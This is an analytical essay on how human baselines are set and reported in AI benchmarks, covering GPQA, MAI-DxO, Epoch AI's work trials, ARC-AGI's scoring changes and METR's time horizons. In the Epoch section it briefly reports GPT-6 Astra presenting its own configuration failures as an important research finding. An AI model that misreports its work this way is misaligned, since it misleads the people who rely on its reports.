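The 89.8 percent figure for experts was accurate enough to show roughly how far models had to go. In 2020 the best models scored below 50 percent, so an error of a few points in the expert figure would have made no difference. Its imprecision began to matter when models got close, as had happened with the 4 percent error rate on Switchboard. In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0 percent and was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU. It led by 0.2 points over a figure that was partly guesswork, and it needed a favourable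 method in which it worked through each question up to 32 times. Under the usual procedure, with five worked examples and one answer, it scored 83.7 percent, below the estimated expert score.

GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has a measured baseline. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues used the freelancing site Upwork to hire contractors who had a PhD in the relevant field or were studying for one. Some wrote questions, and others in the same field tried to answer them. The experts who answered got 65 percent right, or 74 percent when the researchers set aside clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards.

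The researchers then gave each question to three "highly skilled non-experts", people of the same calibre from another field, such as a physicist answering a question in organic chemistry. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour on a typical question. They got 34 percent right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four possible answers. If guessing is 0 and the expert score of 65 percent is 1, the non-experts scored (34 − 25) / (65 − 25) ≈ 0.23.

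The 34 percent is almost the same as the crowdworkers' score on MMLU, but it comes from scientists with a search engine and plenty of time. A chart that labels both lines "non-expert" would hide this difference. GPQA's open-book rule also partly addresses Martínez's objection, since it shows that access to information was not enough to answer the questions.

The wide gap between experts and non-experts on GPQA is partly a product of its design. The question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong. GPQA Diamond, the version that developers usually report, consists of 198 questions selected because the experts agreed on the answer and most non-experts missed it. These groups can't provide a fair human score for Diamond because their answers shaped the selection. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it recruited a new group of experts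 with PhDs, who got 69.7 percent on the Diamond questions, while o1 got about 78 percent.

o1 had a real lead over actual people, which is much better evidence than Gemini's 0.2-point lead. But the result applies only to questions that can be answered in one sitting and have a single correct option. OpenAI warned at the time that it did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

Models have since far exceeded these expert baselines. Google reported 91.9 percent on GPQA Diamond for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, 22 points above the experts OpenAI had hired. At that level the questions barely distinguish the leading models, and developers now use other tests in their public comparisons. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists the tests in OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of November 2026. They include Terminal-Bench-Science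 and Agents' Last Exam, but not MMLU or GPQA. MMLU and GPQA are also missing from the launch results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Developers choose which results to show at launch and may still run an old test without advertising it, so this shows only that the expert baselines are no longer featured in these launch comparisons.

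Comparisons are now mostly with other models. Fable 5.2's 69.9 percent on the programming test FrontierSWE, for example, appears next to 65.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 56.3 percent for Anthropic's previous version. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it compared the model's 72.6 percent on a test of computer use with the 65.7 percent of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some claims still compare models with people. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, described GPT-6.2 Astra as surpassing "top human intelligence in some domains". That may be true, but without a named group of people and task, nobody can check it the way Martínez checked the bar exam claim.

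### Physicians without reference books

In medicine, developers still measure new human baselines. Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates a language model to imitate a panel of doctors with different approaches to diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes a test of the system on 304 unusually difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system starts with little information, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft scored the accuracy of the diagnosis and the cost of reaching it.

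In 2025 Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO was right in about 85 percent of cases and physicians in about 20 percent, which it presented as four times the accuracy of experienced doctors. The physicians were 21 generalists from the US and Britain. They had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues, specialists or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint behind the announcement, reports that they worked on only 56 of the 304 cases, all recent.

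Forbidding search engines was sensible because the cases come from a published series, and a doctor with a browser might have found the answer. The ban on textbooks is harder to justify. A generalist who meets a baffling illness would normally look things up, ask a colleague and refer the patient to a specialist. MAI-DxO had the medical literature from its training and a simulated panel of colleagues. These restrictions on the physicians gave both sides the same information about the patient, but the resulting reference group, generalists who work alone and from memory on cases published because they were difficult, hardly exists in medicine.

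The 2025 comparison doesn't show how much of MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians came from these conditions. Books would have had to more than quadruple the physicians' score to erase the lead, which seems unlikely. The ban on books is therefore more reason to doubt the "four times" figure than to doubt that MAI-DxO did better.

To measure how much reference books help, Microsoft would have to use one group of physicians and one set of cases, and randomly assign which cases each doctor works on with the books and which without. If it instead tested a second group with books on different cases, a higher score could also come from better doctors or easier cases.

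The choice of cases probably also helped the system. A generalist's memory is most likely to fail on rare diseases, and a model's training on a large body of text is most useful there, so a test of only unusually hard cases may exaggerate the advantage a model would have in an ordinary emergency department.

Even if the physicians had books and more typical cases, they would still be generalists working on a simulation, without seeing the patient. A rheumatologist would presumably do better on a rheumatology case, so the physicians' 20 percent is a poor guide to how well medicine can do when a patient reaches the right specialist.

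### What an employer would accept

These comparisons measure models against lawyers, scientists and physicians on questions that have a correct answer, or at least an official mark. Much professional work has neither, and the employer decides whether it is good enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, has tried to use that judgement as the baseline by giving models its own employees' work.

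Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October 2026. Six models each received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research project design and research on AI data centres. Each model had its own workspace, its own Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

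In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models against a rubric listing what good work must get right, the same things Epoch would check in a human employee's work. A score of 100 percent meant that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

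The researchers warn against reading 65 percent as "two-thirds of the way to automation", because the items the models satisfied may be the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Such a report might well earn rubric points for its structure, code and charts, but the mistake would still make it useless. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one.

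The second round, with newer models, followed on 17 November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. Even so, two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the same organisation's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale.

These findings are consistent because the index ranks models against each other, so a model can come first whatever its work is like. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark designers often aim at the limits of earlier AI systems rather than at human performance and prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers train models for the test. All of this can raise a model's benchmark score without making it a better colleague.

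Epoch chose the tasks, wrote the rubrics and decided whether the work passed. *Kelly Hong*, the Epoch AI page that lists Hong's reports, describes the tasks as "manually graded by our own standards". Epoch is as well placed as anyone to judge whether it could automate its own jobs, but its grades are weaker evidence about office work in general. Another employer might accept a cluttered chart or reject one that Epoch likes, and a grader who knows that a machine made the chart may be harsher or more lenient than one who doesn't.

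The rubric also differs from the other baselines in this section in being a fixed standard rather than a measured human score. Hong and colleagues' summary compares a model's chart with a designer's, but gives no average rubric score for employees to set beside the model's 65 percent. People also hand in drafts that a manager sends back, and a new employee can ask questions before starting and fix things afterwards. With one attempt at each task and no help, some of Epoch's staff would surely miss 100 percent as well. A model that falls short of the standard is not ready to work unsupervised at Epoch, but it could still be as good as some of the people who work there under supervision.

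Finally, the set of tasks changes as models improve. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This suits a test meant to find what models can't yet do, but the average then leaves out a success. The effect is small so far. If all tasks counted equally and the charting task had earned full marks, the leaders' average would have been (11 × 65 + 100) / 12 ≈ 68 percent instead of 65. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the models could take over much of its work while their average on the remaining tasks hardly rises.

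## The changing human baseline of ARC-AGI

Solving the ARC-AGI puzzles requires no professional training. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first set in 2019 to test whether a program can work out something new instead of recalling what it learned in training. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn anything a person can. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

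Chollet wanted ARC-AGI's puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI, so the benchmark needs a human baseline to show that people find them easy. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the benchmark, which has had three versions, and "human performance" has meant something different in each.

### Two testers and 1,729 crowd workers

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, had 400 training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and a private set of 100 for competitions. Two people tried the private set. They scored 97 and 98 percent and together solved every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition.

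When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, its results table gave 98 percent as the ARC-AGI-1 score of a "human panel (at least 2 humans)". That was the individual score of the better of two testers; the other scored 97 percent. If the two together solved all 100 puzzles, they must both have solved 95 of them (97 + 98 − 100). The panel's score would then be 95 percent if both people had to solve a puzzle for it to count, and 100 percent if only one did.

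The two were probably not typical. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) write that people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution" could solve over 97 percent of the first version's puzzles without much effort. They also list the lack of a proper human study among its weaknesses.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study by psychologists at New York University, recruited 1,729 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid each $10 to try usually five puzzles, with three attempts at each. On average they solved 76.2 percent of the training puzzles and 64.2 percent of the public evaluation puzzles. About a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles left before finishing. The evaluation average would have been 55.9 percent if they had failed everything they skipped, and 68.9 percent if they had solved it all.

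The average crowd worker failed about a third of the evaluation set, yet 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person. A benchmark that reports only one of these results can make people look either rather mediocre or almost perfect.

The difference between the crowd workers' average and the two testers' scores mattered in late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 percent on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 88 percent with far more computing power. Chollet and colleagues describe this as passing the "nominal human baseline" for the first time. Both scores were at least 9 points above the crowd workers' average and at least 9 points below the testers' scores. The model, the crowd workers and the testers were not all given the same puzzles, but that alone can't explain gaps this wide.

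### What 100 percent meant in ARC-AGI-2

For the second version, ARC Prize ran its own study. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people worked on candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for coming and $5 for each puzzle they solved. A puzzle could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, the limit that also applies to AI systems. Because of this rule, the launch table lists the human panel at 100 percent.

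That 100 percent describes the puzzles that passed the selection, and individual people can still score quite low on them. Suppose ten people try each puzzle and each has an even chance of solving it. The chance that fewer than two succeed is 11 in 1,024, so about 99 percent of the puzzles would pass, though the average person solves only half. Some very hard puzzles would pass too. If nine people try a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve, at least two will succeed about 26 percent of the time.

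The same kind of pooling would raise machine scores. In the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the best program solved 20 percent of the private set. Counting every task that at least one team solved would raise the figure to 49 percent, but nobody would have described that as the programs' score.

How well did individuals do? The answer depends on which puzzles one includes and how one averages:

| Human figure for ARC-AGI-2 | What it counts |
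|---|---|
| 100% | puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | success rate for each puzzle, averaged over puzzles |
| 66% | successes among all attempts, pooled |
| 62% | the same, with candidate puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 60% | ARC Prize's average for the set on which it scores AI |
| about 53% or lower | estimate for that set from the number of people who solved each puzzle |

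The 75 and 66 percent figures differ because the first gives each puzzle equal weight and the second gives each attempt equal weight. If two out of two people solve one puzzle and two out of ten solve another, the average over puzzles is (100 + 20) / 2 = 60 percent, but only 4 of the 12 attempts succeed, or 33 percent. The 75 percent figure is probably also raised by easy training puzzles, which do not count toward AI systems' scores.

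The last row comes from a chart in Chollet and colleagues' paper. On the semi-private set, the 120 puzzles on which ARC Prize scores commercial models, an average of about 4.8 people solved each puzzle. ARC Prize has said that about 9 or 10 people tried each one, which gives a solve rate of about 53 percent (4.8 / 9) or 48 percent (4.8 / 10). Elsewhere it has put the average at seven people, which would give 69 percent. ARC Prize's own figure of 60 percent lies between these results. The 53 percent estimate is therefore less certain than it looks, though all of these figures are well below 100 percent.

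The 100 percent figure can reasonably be defended, because the average scores partly reflect how testers chose to spend their time. They had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per success, so they could earn the most by abandoning hard puzzles and looking for easier ones. The study also counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt. With more patience, many testers would surely have solved more. This is a good argument for publishing both the average and the 100 percent, as the launch table did, but the 100 percent became the headline figure.

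ARC Prize also said that the new version kept "the same relative ease for humans". Its table seems to support this, with averages of 64.2 percent on the first version and 60 percent on the second. ARC Prize labelled all the scores in the table as two-attempt results, but 64.2 percent is the crowd workers' average after three attempts. Their average after two was 60.2 percent, which is even closer to the second version's 60 percent. This is still weak evidence of equal ease, because the crowd workers were paid $10 to work online, while the second group was paid more than ten times as much to come to a test centre. Chollet and colleagues themselves say that people could solve many of the old puzzles almost instantly, while the new ones took an average of 2.7 minutes.

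At the end of 2025, the best AI result on ARC-AGI-2 was about 54 percent. This was just above the lowest estimate of the average person's score, slightly below ARC Prize's figure of 60 percent, and just over half the human panel's 100 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026, which is above every estimate of the average but still below the panel's score, which no individual is known to have achieved.

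### Games scored by the number of moves

The third version replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. Each game has several levels of increasing difficulty.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, reports tests of 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game and had never seen it before, although they could restart the current level. Only first attempts counted because the benchmark is meant to measure learning, and someone who has already played a game has little left to learn. The researchers excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. As before, a game qualified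 only if at least two people completed it.

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with a human player. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. For each level the AI completes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

Because the ratio of human actions to AI actions is squared, an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human on a level gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. A level the AI doesn't complete scores zero. Within a game, the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

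The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that at the launch in March 2026, the human baseline in the scoring formula was the second-best of about ten players, and no level could score more than 100 percent. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had the headline "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These numbers are on different scales, because the 100 percent means that people had completed every game, while the 0.26 percent is an efficiency score. Most of the people in the study would have scored well below 100 percent if scored the same way as the AI systems.

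### From the second-best player to the median

In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline on each level to the median player and the maximum level score to 115 percent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing it, so a lucky player could set a baseline that skill alone would not reach. Under the old maximum, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100 percent.

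Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 14, 20, 30 and 50 actions, and an AI takes 20. Against the second-best player it scores

(14 / 20)² = 0.49

or 49 percent. Against the median player it scores (20 / 20)² = 1, or 100 percent. The same play goes from half marks to full human efficiency.

The revision raised scores by only about half a percentage point, because AI systems were failing to complete levels, and an incomplete level scores zero whichever human sets the baseline. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so any level it completes scores at least (1/5)² = 4 percent. A model with an overall score of 0.26 percent can therefore have completed at most 0.26 / 4 = 6.5 percent of the levels, by weight. Doubling its score on those levels, as in the example, would raise its overall score to about 0.5 percent.

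ARC Prize reports the same half-point gain for people as for models, which is hard to understand. People completed far more levels than the models did, so a looser baseline should have raised their scores much more. In the example, the median player's score rises from 49 to 100 percent. The announcement gives no average human score from before or after the change to explain the half-point figure.

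### Only the players who finished

The median covers only the players who completed the level. With an even number of them, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two, so third place sets the baseline when four or five people finish, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. By the same rule, second place sets it when two or three finish. On levels with two or three finishers, the median player is therefore the same second-best player who set the old baseline, and the revision changed only the maximum score.

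ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games show that only two or three people reached the end in five of them. Two of 12 people finished the game sp80, and two of 14 finished bp35. The last level of a game carries the most weight, and the fewest people set its baseline. METR, a research group that measures how long tasks take people, faces a similar problem because it times successful attempts.

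The public table lists 342 plays, and 145 of them (42 percent) ended with the game completed. *momom2's shortform* called the contrast between 100 percent for people and less than 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had picked its measures to get the result. momom2 objected to the squared penalty, the absence of an average human score, and a baseline that leaves out everyone who failed. Using the published graphs and an AI model's help, momom2 guessed that the average person would score between 40 and 80 percent.

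The public table narrows this range. A player who completes only the first k of a game's n levels can score at most

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

In sp80, which has six levels, this limits the average person to about 35 percent. Over all 25 public games, the limit is about 64 percent. That figure assumes every completed level earns full marks, so the true average must be lower, because many players needed more actions than the median. The private games, on which ARC Prize scores AI, are harder than the public ones.

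ARC Prize has responded to most of the criticism. It says its claim is that people can solve every game, and most of the public games were solved by at least five people. It squares the ratio so that an inefficient search through many possibilities cannot earn a decent score. At the launch, Chollet told critics that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, hardly an elite, and that even the second-best player used many more actions than an ideal run.

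These are good reasons for the scoring rule, and ARC Prize published it in full, so anyone who dislikes the squaring can take the square root of a level score. But the reasons don't justify the headline. An accurate one would have been "The average person scores below 64 percent on the easier games and AI scores 0.26 percent on the harder ones", and the gap would still have been enormous.

Other critics complained that people saw a game on a screen while models had to read each frame as data. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one game on its own, but 97.1 percent with software that researchers at Duke University had built around it, so the model could evidently read that game. On another game it scored zero with or without the software, so the Duke result is weak evidence of how the model would do on games nobody had prepared for.

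### Astra passes the baseline

The near-zero scores lasted only a few months. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent, the highest score until then, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). At that level, the choice between the second-best and the median player as the baseline can make a real difference to the score, because the model completes a good share of the levels and its efficiency on them affects the result.

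OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September with two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both versions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories.

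| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Constantin (2026) emphasizes this result in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* and points out a misleading comparison that spread widely. News reports, including one from Constantin's own outlet, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter to the 7.8 percent that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

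Constantin's title overstates the case, however. The same model chose the moves in both cases, and the adapter, unlike the Duke software, was not built for these games. It lets the model keep its own earlier thoughts. Human players also remember their recent thoughts without writing them down, so the adapter arguably matches the conditions of the human study more closely. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every company's model gets the same help. In the spring, ARC Prize had planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, reasoning that a true AGI shouldn't need them. It now reports both scores with labels.

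In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human parity by this measure. This claim is stronger than the claims of superhuman performance on Atari, where the baseline was a single tester with two hours' practice. The ARC-AGI baseline is the median for players who succeeded, so Astra's lead over the typical player, including those who failed, must be larger.

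The April revision probably did not decide this result either. In the example level, the median was 20 actions, so 51.7 percent fewer would be just under 10, which is fewer than the best of the five people needed. On some levels the second-best player may have needed far fewer actions than the median, but a lead this large would remain under a considerably stricter baseline.

People still play the games at a far lower cost. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the semi-private set, or about $342 a game. The efficiency score counts only moves, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

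By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 100 percent on the leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7. No overall score can exceed 100 percent, so a model that matches the median player on every level gets the same result as one that needs half as many moves. ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it did not claim that Astra was AGI. It is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself. Human baselines for these tests will be much harder to establish by bringing people in for 90-minute sessions.

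## Human working time as the unit in METR's time horizons

The baseline in ARC-AGI-3 is the number of moves people need to finish a level. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do without human help, instead uses the time people need to finish a task. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to have a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour time horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person, so its time horizon does not show how long it can run on its own.

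Working time has a practical advantage over a percentage score, because METR can extend the scale by adding longer tasks, while a percentage score stops at 100. The same chart can therefore show models that manage a few seconds' work and models that manage a day's work. On the first version of that chart, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### From hours to a horizon

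The original suite had 170 tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks of between about a minute and 30 hours from a collection called HCAST, and seven AI research tasks of at least eight hours. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them.

METR pays contractors to do the tasks so that it can compare AI with them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these baseliners are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the HCAST tasks they earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed.

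The baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and, like the AI, they know almost nothing about the project beforehand. A developer who had worked on the same code for a year would need less time. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

METR then combines the times of the people who succeeded, using the geometric mean. If three people take 1, 2 and 8 hours,

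geometric mean = (1 × 2 × 8)^(1/3) ≈ 2.5 hours

arithmetic mean = (1 + 2 + 8) / 3 ≈ 3.7 hours

The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person than the arithmetic mean does. It suits working times because they tend to differ by multiples, and someone who takes twice as long as usual cancels out someone who takes half as long.

Each model attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100 percent on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. For a task that takes people t hours, the formula that METR gives is equivalent to

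chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its "80 percent time horizon", which METR also publishes, is one hour.

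A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Averages, failures and estimates

One of the method's main authors, writing for METR nine months after the first paper, estimated that different conventions for treating the human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, using the arithmetic mean would increase the average human times by about 25 percent.

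Failed attempts raise a harder problem. Suppose a fourth person gives up on the task above after six hours. METR ignores that attempt, although it is evidence that the task would have taken this person more than six hours. The geometric mean for all four people would then be at least

(1 × 2 × 8 × 6)^(1/4) ≈ 3.1 hours

instead of 2.5. Counting failures makes tasks longer and therefore gives the models longer horizons. METR left failures out because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. ARC Prize also calculates its human baseline only from players who finished, and in both cases the choice makes AI look weaker than it would if the failures counted.

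*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. It is stable because the formula uses only the ratio t/h. If every human time is 1.4 times as long, every horizon is too, and the proportional growth from one model to the next stays the same.

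For some tasks METR has no human time, because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. A METR researcher then estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help, or METR uses the time someone took while checking that the task worked. To test the estimates, METR compared them with successful human times on tasks that had both. METR inferred from this comparison that about 80 percent of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Single human attempts were somewhat more accurate, with 80 percent within a factor of about three. If the errors are independent, averaging three attempts reduces that factor to about 1.8.

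These errors probably make the strongest models' horizons too long. In any list of uncertain task lengths, the longest entries are disproportionately overestimates, and the strongest models are the ones that succeed on those tasks. A rough correction reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on the chart in March 2026, by 25 to 40 percent, though METR could not rule out that the true effect was zero. The correction for failed attempts is of similar size but in the opposite direction, so it is unclear whether the published figure for such a model is too high or too low.

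### More long tasks, fewer measured times

Most of the tasks that drove the original results took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). As models improved, METR needed longer tasks. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which brought the suite from 170 to 228. METR reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Six of the original 14 had measured human times, compared with five of the 31, and METR used estimates for the other 26.

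The models whose old and new horizons METR published side by side kept their order, but some of the horizons changed a lot:

| Model | Horizon before revision | Horizon after revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

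Time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress appeared faster. The doubling time for the trend since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For the trend since 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. METR attributed the faster recent trend to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, and considered the new suite an improvement overall.

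The revision also reduced the stated uncertainty. The upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing tasks and attempts at random from its own data, and it treats the human time for each task as exact. Adding long tasks can therefore narrow an interval even if most of their human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times would widen the intervals by a modest 14 percent, but this covers only random errors. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

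### Why long tasks matter more for strong models

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. It had plenty of both for the models of 2023. But a strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so a few of the longest tasks determine where the curve crosses 50 percent.

Even in the original paper, failures in one range of task lengths could change a model's time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60 percent of tasks of one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

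By March 2026 the problem was much worse. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of that interval depends on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the estimate fell from just under 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the fall came from the handful of AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had done exceptionally well. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

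The long-run trend is much less sensitive to such problems. Suppose METR's lengths for the longest tasks are all double what they should be. The latest model's time horizon is then one doubling too high, while the horizon of a model that can manage only ten-minute tasks hardly changes. One false doubling out of twelve makes little difference to the average growth rate since 2019, but one out of three could account for an apparent speed-up in the past year. The METR author concedes this point and credits it to a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who had noticed that most of the longer tasks had no human times.

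### Witkin's objection to the sample

Witkin thinks the human data are too poor to support the chart. METR recruited its HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 140 baseliners made 563 attempts, about four each. The original time horizon study used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. Witkin argues that three people from one social network cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone people in general.

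Witkin also objects that hourly pay rewards baseliners for working slowly, which would make every task look longer and every model look better. METR did pay two bonuses. Baseliners who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it, and the fastest also received the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. At $80 an hour and an average of four hours, the bonuses would be $160 and $320. Someone who finished in three hours rather than five would lose $160 in wages but gain $320 if nobody else was faster. People who expect to be fastest therefore have a good reason to hurry, but everyone else has a financial reason to work slowly.

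METR's answer to such criticism is that the trend matters most and doesn't depend on precise human times. Its author accepts that the choice of baseliners was a judgement call and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, but argues that the important thing was to treat all tasks consistently. When METR added random errors to the human times, its results barely changed, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000 and a two- or threefold error is small by comparison.

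This is a good defence of the doubling time, but it doesn't answer Witkin's objection to the horizons themselves. If baseliners took twice as long as ordinary professionals would have, the growth rate would be correct but a "12-hour" model would have a horizon of six hours. Many readers of the chart care about the number of hours because they want to know what work a model could take over. METR's defence also assumes that the sample is equally biased at every task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

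Witkin goes too far, however, in concluding that we learn "almost nothing" about the pace of automation from the benchmark. Even a biased sample of three can distinguish a five-minute task from a five-hour one, and models' progress from the first to the second is informative.

### A fixed 50 percent, or the human success rate

Baseliners fail too, especially on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a model should not need to succeed half the time at every task length if people can't do so either. It proposes comparing models with the success rate that people actually reached. An invented example shows how much this could matter:

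| Success rate | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Older model | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Newer model | 95% | 75% | 45% |

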